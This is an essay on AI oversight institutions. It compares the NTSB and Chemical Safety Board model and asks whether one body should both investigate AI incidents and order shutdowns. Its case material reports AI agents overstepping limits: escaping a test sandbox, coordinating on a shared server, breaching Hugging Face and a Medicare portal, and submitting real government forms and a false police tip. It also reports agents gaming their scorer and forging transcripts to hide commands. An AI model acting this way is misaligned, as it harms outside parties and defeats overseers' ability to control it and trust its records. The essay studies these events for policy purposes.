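# Separating incident investigation from shutdown enforcement in AI oversight bodies

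## What are the two jobs, and why might one body not do both?

After an aircraft crashes or a chemical plant explodes, someone has to find out why, and someone has to decide whether similar aircraft or plants may keep operating. Some governments give these two jobs to different bodies. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the Chemical Safety Board (CSB) find causes but cannot order anyone to stop operating, while many other agencies both investigate and enforce. Artificial intelligence (AI) has no settled arrangement of either kind. Members of the US Congress proposed several arrangements in 2026, some in response to an incident that July in which AI systems being tested at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

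### The breach of July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. The test used AI agents, which are models that can use tools and take long chains of actions without a person approving each one. Every agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment without direct access to the internet, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents could still install software packages through Artifactory, an internal server they all shared.

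There had been problems with that server for two months. By OpenAI's account, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried and failed to reach the internet through it on 8 May, and on 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. By 26 May agents had reached the internet, and at about that time an internal team noticed the notes and the forbidden access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

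The activity continued until it disabled the server on 4 July. OpenAI took the server offline the next day, closed the holes it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The managers in charge of incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand what it meant, although responders had come across it in June.

On 8 July agents found a new way to pass notes and a new way to reach the internet. Over the next few days they combined login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, ran code on 41 of the worker servers behind its dataset service, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two researchers from METR, a non-profit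 that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote the report.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion on its own. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and the company connected it to the Hugging Face attack a day later. OpenAI stopped the active ExploitGym runs and, by 23 July, shut down the work it knew of on that family of internal research models. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the prototype that had done most of the damage, which it had never meant to release.

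OpenAI investigated itself with help from the security firm CrowdStrike, and said it also contributed to a separate post-mortem by Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026). The METR and Redwood researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information from what they published. Their terms excluded OpenAI's investigation process and planned fixes, so judging the advice of 27 June was not part of their job. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, pointed out that the researchers also had no access to the unreleased model, which had powered 95% of the agents.

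Public officials, by contrast, were examining OpenAI's conduct. Fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to learn whether its safety controls had broken state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). A company can be reckless or break the law for reasons that explain very little about why 700 agents attacked someone else's servers.

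It is harder to say who could have ordered the system stopped. By OpenAI's account, every stop was the company's own decision. Lawyers and officials interviewed for *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) disagreed even about what penalties were available afterwards. The main federal anti-hacking law requires proof that a defendant knew the access was unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. Some thought the Federal Trade Commission could investigate and fine the company for an unfair or deceptive practice. The White House had recently restricted the release of some advanced models, but limits on releases do not obviously cover a prototype used only inside the company. Representative Ted Lieu, a sponsor of a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order such shutdowns, wanted the government to have "clear authority" to do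 so, according to *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (Politico, 2026). His wording implies that the government's existing authority is unclear at best. Courts can also order a company to stop, but only once somebody sues. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reported a suit by a public interest law group on 29 September, two months after OpenAI had switched the model off.

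### Four functions

People who call for AI "oversight" usually have several functions in mind at once, and the breach helps to pull them apart.

An investigator is a body that establishes what happened and why, whatever other powers it holds. The work is slow, and early answers can be wrong. In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI said the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. METR, with five more weeks and many transcripts, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, and that the ones that began looking for a way to cheat had usually received impossible tasks. The two explanations call for different repairs, because better protection for answer keys would do little about impossible tasks. The Decoder reported that METR thinks outside researchers would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff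 and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour to find the cause in such a case.

Someone sets the rules for what a developer may do, and with what precautions, before anything goes wrong. The sandbox rules in force in July 2026 were OpenAI's own. In October, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a voluntary list of ten practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. The practices include collecting evidence, shutting down undesired activity and checking containment before agents resume work, all of which the company would do itself.

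A shutdown order is a binding instruction to stop, suspend or restrict an AI system. An enforcer is a body that can compel a company to act, by order, penalty or withdrawal of permission. An investigator without the power to compel can only make a safety recommendation, a formal proposal that the recipient may decline. A body that can stop a system can also give it a clearance, which is a decision to approve the system or let it keep running. The advice of 27 June would have been a clearance if a public overseer had given it.

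The breach had no equivalent of an appeal, because no outside body gave an order that anyone could contest. An appeal body decides whether the enforcer had the power to act and good enough grounds for acting. Appeals are likely to catch more wrongful stops than wrongful clearances. A company that loses money every day its model is off has a strong reason to appeal, but a developer is content with a clearance, and the people it puts at risk may not know that it exists. In June, for example, Hugging Face did not know that anyone at OpenAI was deciding whether to stop the test.

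Institutions can divide these functions in many ways, but the dispute here concerns finding the causes of incidents and ordering a shutdown. A combined body does both. In a split arrangement, one body investigates and recommends, and another decides and enforces.

### What counts as an incident

An investigator needs to know which events to investigate. NIST, NSA and CISA quote NIST's existing definition of a cybersecurity incident and do not define "incident" by itself. The quoted definition covers an occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or an information system, as well as a violation, or imminent threat of violation, of law or security policies.

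They also define an "SI control incident", where SI stands for super intelligence, the current US administration's term for advanced AI. In a control incident, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator has explicitly or implicitly imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an agent follows commands that an outsider hid in a web page, the agencies count the resulting actions as instructed and do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident. A control incident does not have to harm an outside party.

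A control near-miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

In a cybersecurity incident a computer system is the target, and in a control incident an AI system is the source. One event can be both, as the attack on Hugging Face was. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that was only a control incident, since nobody had hacked anything. Anthropic, another AI developer, had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. Over two separate months it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed.

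Under these definitions, the failed attempt of 8 May looks like a near miss, and the internet access of 26 May, six weeks before anyone outside OpenAI suffered serious harm, looks like a control incident. Control incidents range from trivial to very grave, and the three agencies left a severity scale to future work, so somebody still has to judge whether a given incident justifies a stop.

### How that judgment can go wrong

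An overseer can leave a dangerous system running or stop a safe one. Stopping a safe system also does harm, and sometimes it reduces safety. For example, ExploitGym was a safety test that OpenAI used to decide what safeguards a model would need before release, and a needless halt would have deprived OpenAI of that information.

Defensive bias is a tendency to read evidence in a way that protects one's own earlier decisions. An agency that cleared a model in June might blame alarming logs in July on faulty test equipment. This is the plainest reason not to give both jobs to one body, because an investigator with the power to stop a system will sometimes have to ask whether it should have used that power sooner. The bias can also work against the developer. An agency that has shut down a popular model, despite great disruption to the public, also has a decision to protect, and may keep finding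 danger in ambiguous results long after the fault has gone.

Case-building bias is an investigator's tendency to overrate a case they have built against someone when they later have to decide it. Suppose a team spends three months collecting evidence that a model deceived its testers, then gives that evidence more weight in the shutdown decision than someone new to the case would. The likely error is an unjustified shutdown, but the error depends on whom the case is against. If the team had spent those months building a case against the supplier of a leaky server, it might be too quick to blame the server and leave the model running.

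Persuasion is pressure from outside, and here it means selecting, framing or arguing evidence to move a decision beyond what the full facts would justify. A developer might win permission to carry on by showing the overseer thirty reassuring transcripts out of a thousand. A competitor or campaigner could use thirty frightening ones to push for a stop.

Selection can mislead even when nobody intends it to. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the investigators' understanding of what the agents had been doing "shifted greatly" on their last visit, when OpenAI gave them a much fuller set of data, as Jackson and Ford reported. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that wanting to keep good relations with AI companies, and not to discourage them from inviting outsiders in again, had affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction.

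The AI system can also persuade its overseers. The investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI to analyse it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. Some of the material was false. Agents had worked out how to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found such substitutions, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it checked. Forgery goes beyond persuasion as defined here, but an overseer who relies on a system's own records, or on a related model's summary of them, is vulnerable to both.

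### Two other separations

Two older arguments about regulators sound similar but concern different problems. One is that an agency with a duty to help an industry grow may go easy on it, whether or not the agency has any past decision to defend. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed nuclear power until Congress broke it up in 1974. Its regulatory successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has no duty to promote the industry, but it both investigates and enforces, so removing promotion did not settle whether one body should do both jobs.

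The other argument is about independence from the company, which was the subject of most of the criticism after the Hugging Face breach. Jackson and Ford objected that OpenAI had decided who the investigators were and what they saw, and would also decide what to do about the findings. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reported the same complaint from Senator Ed Markey, whose bill would set up a public investigating board. The complaint is strong, but a single government agency with powers to investigate and to shut systems down would answer it completely, as would two agencies. The breach is good evidence that somebody outside the developer should do these jobs, but it leaves open whether one body or two should do them.

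The choice depends on which weakness a combined body would be more prone to. It might defend its past decisions, interpreting each new incident in a way that justifies its last clearance or shutdown order. Or it might be too easily persuaded by a developer that has most of the evidence and much of the expertise, or by the AI system under investigation.

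## How do the NTSB and the Chemical Safety Board work without enforcement power?

The NTSB can force an aircraft manufacturer to hand over design data, but it cannot force the manufacturer to change the design. That power belongs to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the part of the Department of Transportation that certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots and can ground any of them. The CSB has a similar relationship with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and with the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplace safety. Both boards can compel evidence but depend on others to act on their findings. The NTSB is not completely separate from enforcement, however, and the companies it investigates help to gather the facts.

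### From launch to probable cause

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aircraft accident in the United States, along with serious railway, pipeline and marine accidents, and lets it choose which road crashes to investigate. The agency cannot examine every accident closely. The Arnolt Center, a journalism centre at Indiana University, reported in *Fly By* that fewer than 100 investigators respond to more than 1,200 aviation events a year. NTSB officials said they prioritize events likely to lead to industry-wide recommendations.

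For a major crash, the NTSB sends a "Go Team" led by an investigator-in-charge. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, its investigation takes priority over any other federal agency's. Other agencies may run their own inquiries, and all of them, including the NTSB, must share what they learn. But if the Attorney General, after consulting the Board's chair, concludes that someone may have caused the accident by an intentional criminal act, the FBI takes the lead and the NTSB may continue investigating. An AI agent that broke into another company's servers would be hard to classify under that rule, because the act would look like a crime even if no person had intended it.

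NTSB investigators may enter the site, take away wreckage, copy records and question anyone who knows something relevant. Only the Board decides how to test the evidence, who tests it and who watches. It can subpoena witnesses and documents. Under the U.S. Code, if someone ignores a subpoena, the Board has to ask a federal court to enforce it, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt. Anyone who knowingly hides part of a crashed aircraft faces up to ten years in prison.

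In 2024 Congress gave the Board the power to require manufacturers, their suppliers and their parent companies to provide recorded data, the information needed to read it, and the design and performance data needed for independent simulations of the accident. A similar power would matter a great deal in an AI investigation, and the outside researchers who examined the OpenAI breach did not have one.

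Investigators gather and analyse facts in overlapping stages. For example, they may go back to the manufacturer with new questions after finding a puzzling engine reading. Staff then write a draft report that sets out the sequence of events and proposes a probable cause, which here means the Board's best explanation of the accident, not grounds for an arrest or a search as in criminal law. In a major case, the Board's five members vote on the cause, changes to the draft and the recommendations. An office director can approve the report in a lesser case. The FAA and other agencies may help gather facts, but the law bars them from the decision on probable cause.

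The NTSB tries to finish an investigation within 12 to 24 months, according to its publication *The Investigative Process*. Since 2024, it has had to explain the delay to Congress when a report takes more than two years, and again every 90 days until the report is done. It can issue urgent recommendations before the investigation ends. Even so, anyone deciding whether to ground an aircraft the morning after a crash has to do so without the NTSB's conclusions.

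The NTSB's rules in *Title 49* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describe its investigations as fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties" that do not determine anyone's rights, liability or blame. Congress supported that aim in the U.S. Code by barring anyone who sues for damages over an accident from relying on any part of the NTSB's report about it. In the helicopter case *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a federal court struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*.

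That protection has limits. The Board's regulations distinguish the investigator's factual report from the report containing the Board's conclusions, and litigants can often use the facts. The bar also applies only to suits for damages. The FAA can open an enforcement case over the same events, so a pilot or airline that is candid with the NTSB still takes some risk.

### The companies inside the investigation

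The NTSB has about 400 employees and cannot employ a specialist in every engine and control system, so it borrows specialists through what it calls the party system. The investigator-in-charge invites organisations to supply technical experts if their staff, products or activities were involved in the accident. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, the Board has complete discretion over whom to invite, except that the FAA is automatically a party. After an airliner crash, the parties usually include the airline, the unions and the makers of the airframe and engines. Their experts join working groups, each led by an NTSB investigator. A major investigation can involve more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

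Nobody who represents claimants or insurers, or who holds a legal position, may serve as a party representative. Representatives from outside the government must certify that they are there to help the safety investigation, not to prepare for litigation, although the NTSB acknowledges in its form that facts they learn may later be used in court. The Board can expel a party that withholds information or disobeys instructions. At the end of the investigation, any organisation involved in the accident may send the Board its own proposed findings and probable cause.

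The arrangement gives the Board quick access to people who know how the machine works, but it also lets them help decide which parts to examine and what the data mean. Their employers may face hundreds of millions of dollars in claims. The FAA also has a conflict of interest if it approved the design that failed.

The investigation of TWA Flight 800 exposed the weakness. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators eventually focused on the fuel tank in the middle of the wing, which was heated by air-conditioning machinery beneath it. Boeing, a party to the investigation, had in 1980 studied the heating of that tank in a military version of the 747 for the US Air Force, but the NTSB did not receive the study until 1999. By then, its investigators had already run their own 747 test flights to measure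 tank temperatures. Boeing said it had not deliberately withheld the study.

The Board's final report in 2000 was still unfavourable to the company. The Board found that vapour in the tank had exploded, most likely after a short circuit elsewhere sent excess voltage into the tank's wiring. It also criticised the decision to design and certify the 747 with heat sources under the tank and no means of making the vapour less flammable. So taking part in an investigation does not guarantee a manufacturer a favourable verdict. This offers little reassurance, though, because TWA 800 is well known as a result of the study coming to light. If a firm never disclosed the decisive document, the public would not learn that it had withheld anything.

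The NTSB asked RAND, a policy research organisation, to review its methods. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) regarded the parties as an essential source of knowledge about design and operations, but were concerned that the same firms were likely to be defendants in later lawsuits. They recommended strengthening the party process rather than abolishing it, along with better training and facilities and a broader statement of causes. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* that other experts wanted the Board to turn to government laboratories and universities instead. That would reduce the conflict of interest, but these institutions would be less familiar with the particular aircraft.

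Under rules the NTSB issued in 2017, a party that reviews its own procedures because of an accident must tell the investigator-in-charge and hand over the findings. The rule would not have required Boeing to disclose its study, because the study was done 16 years before the aircraft exploded. The NTSB might have obtained it by using its power to demand design data, but only if someone there had known what to ask for. An investigator of an AI incident would have the same problem getting a developer's internal test results, and separating investigation from enforcement does not solve it.

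### Recommendations and replies

The NTSB addresses its safety recommendations to whoever could prevent a similar accident, such as a regulator, a manufacturer, a union or a state government. On 27 October 2026, it issued six after finding that an uncrewed vessel belonging to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, a federal agency, had been hard to detect and poorly monitored. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB tells recipients that it "can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment". It asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent.

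The U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the FAA, to reply in writing within 90 days and state whether the department intends to adopt all of a recommendation, part of it or none. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department plans to adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The Board publishes both the recommendation and the reply. Each year the Secretary must also send Congress a list of the recommendations on airline operations that the department has refused or has not finished carrying out.

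On 28 July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) replaced the internal procedures it had used since 1994. Its agencies must now meet the NTSB at least quarterly and tell the Secretary's office about serious disagreements, including any deadlock over regulatory costs. The order also makes the 30-day limit for urgent recommendations department policy. But where the statute allows the Secretary "to refuse", the order directs officials to "identify barriers that prevent adopting the recommendation". The order cannot change the statute, but it can produce replies that leave unclear whether a barrier amounts to a refusal. This matters because a clear public refusal is one of the few forms of pressure the Board has.

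Recipients eventually carry out most of the NTSB's recommendations. By August 2024 the NTSB had issued more than 15,500 recommendations to over 2,470 recipients and closed more than 12,700 of them, according to its *History of The National Transportation Safety Board*. Recipients had carried out the recommended action in 82% of the closed cases, which works out to about two thirds of all recommendations issued.

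The Board decides when an action is good enough, and it can accept an alternative that meets the same aim. The percentage also doesn't reflect delay. In December 1996, five months after TWA 800, the Board asked the FAA to require changes that would keep explosive vapour out of fuel tanks, and the FAA issued its final rule in July 2008. Some recipients would have made the change without being asked, and a Board that cares about its adoption rate has some incentive to ask for less. The 82% is decent evidence that an investigator without enforcement powers can get things changed, but weaker evidence that it can get a dangerous system stopped in time. The DC-10's faulty cargo door was a test of this in the 1970s.

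### Appeals against the FAA

The NTSB also acts as a kind of court, hearing appeals from pilots, mechanics and airlines whose certificates the FAA has denied, suspended or revoked. It also hears appeals against some FAA fines and against Coast Guard decisions on mariners' licences. An administrative law judge holds the hearing, and either side can then appeal to the Board's five members. In an emergency the FAA can make a suspension or revocation take effect at once, and the Board has 60 days to decide the appeal.

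The Board can therefore end an enforcement action, though it cannot begin one. In AI oversight terms, the NTSB is an investigator that also hears appeals against another agency's enforcement decisions. This overlap could bring back some of the problems that separation was meant to remove. The members might vote that a pilot's mistake caused a crash and later hear that pilot's appeal against losing a licence, with a reason to defend their earlier finding.

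The overlap is smaller in the cases that would matter most for AI. Many of these appeals concern individuals. When the FAA grounds a whole fleet by an order that doesn't change any certificates, the manufacturer or airline has to challenge it in a federal appeals court rather than before the NTSB.

### How the Board became independent

The United States tried several arrangements before it settled on this one. From 1926 the Department of Commerce investigated air crashes while it also regulated and promoted aviation. The department had to find the cause of an accident "even if that meant embarrassing itself or American companies", in the words of the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. In 1938 Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Authority to regulate the industry, with a three-member Air Safety Board to investigate accidents and recommend improvements. The board was meant to work free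 of pressure from industry or government, but it reported its results to the Authority and needed the Authority's approval for its rules on reporting accidents, according to the National Archives' *Records of the Civil Aeronautics Board*.

The Air Safety Board lasted two years. President Roosevelt (1940), in *Statement on the Civil Aeronautics Authority Under the New Reorganization Plans*, complained of friction within the board and called it "helpless to take positive steps" to prevent accidents from recurring. He moved its work to a new Civil Aeronautics Board, which could also write safety rules and suspend or revoke certificates after a hearing. One body could then promptly turn its findings into "corrective action". This remains the best short argument for a combined body. Roosevelt also insisted that accident investigation would be just as independent as before.

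Pilots and airlines were unhappy with the change. *Time* magazine's *Transport Confession* reported that they had flown for 15 months without an accident under the old system, and that the months after the change brought four fatal airline accidents and a fifth that destroyed an aircraft. Five accidents are far too few to blame on the reorganisation. The article also described a crash in November 1940, when a United Air Lines aircraft hit a mountain near Salt Lake City, killing all ten people on board, after the radio beam that guided pilots to the airport had failed. The new Board's report found that the beam had been malfunctioning for three hours without any of the four people assigned to monitor it noticing, and that one operator had overslept and arrived five hours late.

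So a combined body published a damning account of the government's failures within months of being created. But the Board was criticising another agency, which is much easier than criticising itself. *Time* mistook the operators for the Board's employees. Under the 1940 reorganisation, the Civil Aeronautics Administration ran air traffic control and the airways.

The Civil Aeronautics Board investigated air accidents for a quarter of a century, though it lost its safety rulemaking to the new FAA in 1958. When Congress combined the transport agencies into a new Department of Transportation, the Senate Government Operations Committee (1966) proposed an independent, bipartisan safety board inside the department. Congress expected one organisation with a clear mission to do more for safety than separate agencies for air, rail and road. The NTSB opened on 1 April 1967 with 185 staff from the Civil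 Aeronautics Board's Bureau of Safety, according to the State Aviation Journal's *National Transportation Safety Board Marks 50 Years of Saving Lives*.

Within eight years, Congress had decided that independence inside the department was not enough, and it made the Board a separate agency from 1 April 1975. Congress reasoned in the law that a proper investigation has to examine regulators' own practices and rules, and may reach conclusions that embarrass their officials. It concluded that no agency could do that unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other. This is a strong argument about defensive bias, but it is legislators' judgment, not a finding from comparing the two arrangements. Since then, the NTSB has often directed more recommendations at the regulator than at any other party, according to an account of the Board's work in InterPilot (2017).

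Congress also gave the Board some protection from the White House. No more than three of the five members may belong to one party, they serve five-year terms, and the U.S. Code allows the president to remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Board sends its budget requests to Congress and the president at the same time, and no other agency may require the Board to get its approval first. President Trump nonetheless dismissed one member, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, so the removal clause may protect members less than its wording suggests.

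### The Chemical Safety Board

Congress created the CSB in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, using the NTSB as its model, after a 1984 disaster at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and a 1989 explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23. EPA and OSHA already investigated chemical accidents, but the Senate committee behind the provision argued that agencies with enforcement duties tend to look for violations of existing rules and neglect causes that broke no rule. This problem is separate from defensive bias, because an inspector with no past decision to protect may still stop looking after finding a violation to punish. The committee's argument applies with some force to AI, which has so few binding rules that an investigator who looked only for violations might find nothing to report.

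The CSB did not operate for its first seven years. The first Bush administration appointed no members, and the Clinton administration decided in 1995 not to fund the board and left accident investigation to EPA and OSHA. Congress funded the board in late 1997, and it opened in January 1998. Later administrations have tried to abolish it.

The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has powers like the NTSB's, on a smaller scale. It investigates accidental chemical releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. It can enter plants, demand documents and summon witnesses, and litigants cannot use its conclusions in suits for damages. EPA and OSHA may be at the same plant at the same time, building cases for penalties. OSHA has only six months from a violation to issue a citation, so it usually decides whether to punish well before the CSB explains what happened.

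When the CSB makes a recommendation to EPA, EPA must reply in writing within 180 days, twice as long as the Secretary of Transportation gets. It must state whether it will start a rulemaking or issue orders to carry out the recommendation, and give reasons for whatever it declines to do. The Secretary of Labor, who oversees OSHA, has the same duty. The Act doesn't require this of companies, trade associations or state governments, which receive many of the CSB's recommendations.

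An agency that must reply to a recommendation does not have to carry it out. In 2006 the CSB studied explosions of combustible dust, such as sugar or flour dust, and recommended that OSHA write a standard to prevent them. Two years later sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. OSHA began work on a standard in 2009. In 2013 the CSB voted to classify OSHA's response as unacceptable, which was about the strongest step it could take, and in 2017 OSHA dropped the standard from its agenda.

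## Do people tell more to an investigator who cannot punish them?

The CSB cannot fine a plant manager, which weakens it when a recipient ignores its recommendations. But supporters of such investigators claim that people speak more freely to someone who cannot punish them. They argue that people who fear a penalty disclose less, so investigators miss some of the causes of an incident, and those undiscovered causes lead to more incidents. Each step can fail. People may keep quiet for reasons other than fear, investigators may find the cause without their help, and a regulator may leave a known cause uncorrected, as OSHA did with combustible dust.

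Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation, reflects this argument. It makes prevention the sole purpose of an accident investigation and keeps the investigation separate from any proceedings to assign blame or liability. Countries may release witness statements and cockpit recordings for other uses only if an authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to future investigations. The same no-blame principle covers near misses, and *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) treats it as a tested model for AI. US law bars the use of NTSB reports in suits for damages for a similar purpose.

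Airlines and hospitals often do the same internally. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes managers who don't use their safety teams' information to discipline staff, so that staff feel able to speak honestly. This explains the practice but doesn't show that staff say more. Some evidence on that point comes from American pilots.

### From the FAA to NASA

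Between 1968 and 1971 the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near collisions in the air. It promised immunity to people who reported, then revoked the promise after about a year. Reports fell so sharply that the agency abandoned the scheme, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). Pilots and others who had contributed to the FAA's research on near collisions also believed that the agency had manipulated or left out their data.

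In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in northern Virginia, killing 92 people. The investigation found that aviation organisations were not sharing safety information with one another, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. The FAA started a broader reporting scheme the following spring and again offered to waive penalties. Most aviation organisations opposed it. A pilots' magazine later explained that citizens were usually "reluctant to work with the cops who might punish them".

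The FAA then turned to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, to act as an "honest broker". In April 1976 NASA began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects reports, removes names and warns the FAA and others about hazards. The number of reports rose about tenfold and soon exceeded 5,000 a year, compared with the 2,000 its designers had expected.

The FAA received the near-collision reports throughout, so the fall in reporting suggests that immunity mattered. In 1976 the FAA was already offering immunity and the main change was who received the reports, so the rise suggests that independence from the enforcer mattered too. Neither episode was a controlled experiment. Pilots' and controllers' organisations began recommending the NASA scheme to their members as it started, which must account for some of the increase, although they might not have done so without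 NASA. Eisenbraun also took the figures from congressional hearings in 1979, where the same organisations were defending immunity. But the reported rise was tenfold, so there would still be an increase even if the figures were greatly exaggerated.

### What the scheme protects

The current rules are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). NASA returns the part of the form that bears the reporter's name, keeps no copy, and deletes details that could identify anyone involved. The FAA may not use the report in an enforcement case. If it learns of the violation from another source, it can still investigate and record a finding, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their certificate, provided that:

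- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years; and
- the person reported it to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

Confidentiality also has exceptions. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to the NTSB, with copies to the FAA, and does not remove the names. The FAA states that, apart from these exceptions, NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. Boldmethod, a flight-training site, puts the total number of reports at more than 1.5 million.

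The ASRS therefore offers the least protection in the most serious cases. It is good evidence about how to learn of near misses and honest mistakes, but weaker evidence about how to investigate something like the attack on Hugging Face, which might fall under the exclusion for crimes. The number of reports is also an imperfect measure of candour. Pilots often file to obtain the waiver, as AOPA acknowledges, and those who do have a reason to describe a violation as inadvertent.

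Still, the reports sometimes removed a danger. On a dark night, controllers cleared a pilot approaching Las Vegas to descend to 3,500 feet, and he did. He was worried about the terrain and had to ask at least three times before anyone told him that the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. His was the second such report, and NASA alerted the FAA, which changed its procedures at Las Vegas before anyone hit a mountain. All three steps of the argument held in this case, although the last one depended on an agency that could change the rules.

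The scheme's own advisory committee admitted in 1979 that the scheme had not yet significantly changed the organisations that run the aviation system. FAA regional directors said they had learned nothing significant from it. They were hardly neutral, since an ASRS study had recently contradicted the FAA's projections of near collisions.

### What immunity cost

Under the original rules, one timely report protected everyone involved in the incident from enforcement. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA, tried to end this immunity in 1979 while keeping reports anonymous. He said the FAA had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had prevented another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation.

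Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, disputed how much of this was due to immunity. About 28% of the cases had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within 45 days whether a report existed, and Burton traced another 40% to faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. By his count, these problems still left nearly a third of the cases unexplained.

In a compromise, the two sides agreed that each report would protect only the person who filed it, and only if that person had no past violation. The FAA could still finish its investigation and record a finding. Eisenbraun feared that some people would stop reporting, but the scheme later grew, which suggests that confidentiality and a narrower waiver were enough without blanket immunity.

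### The late disclosures of 2026

AI developers were also slow to tell others what their systems had done. One of Anthropic's 20 stray visa applications dated from May and the other 19 from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic described them publicly on 9 October, along with a tip that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. The model, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, had said it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police first heard of this from Anthropic on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam.

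OpenAI's delay in Australia had more serious consequences. On 19 June, while researching medical spending, one of its agents hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, about a "security vulnerability", using an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff saw the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

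These delays do not prove that companies hide things when they fear punishment, because most of the delay came before the companies had noticed anything to hide. Hoefer reported that Anthropic detected the Philadelphia tip in late September, so it took about two months to find the tip and no more than a few weeks to tell the police. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to document the Medicare breach and another four to report it. Fear of punishment might explain those four weeks, but so might disorganisation. OpenAI conceded that it had handled its response badly (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*).

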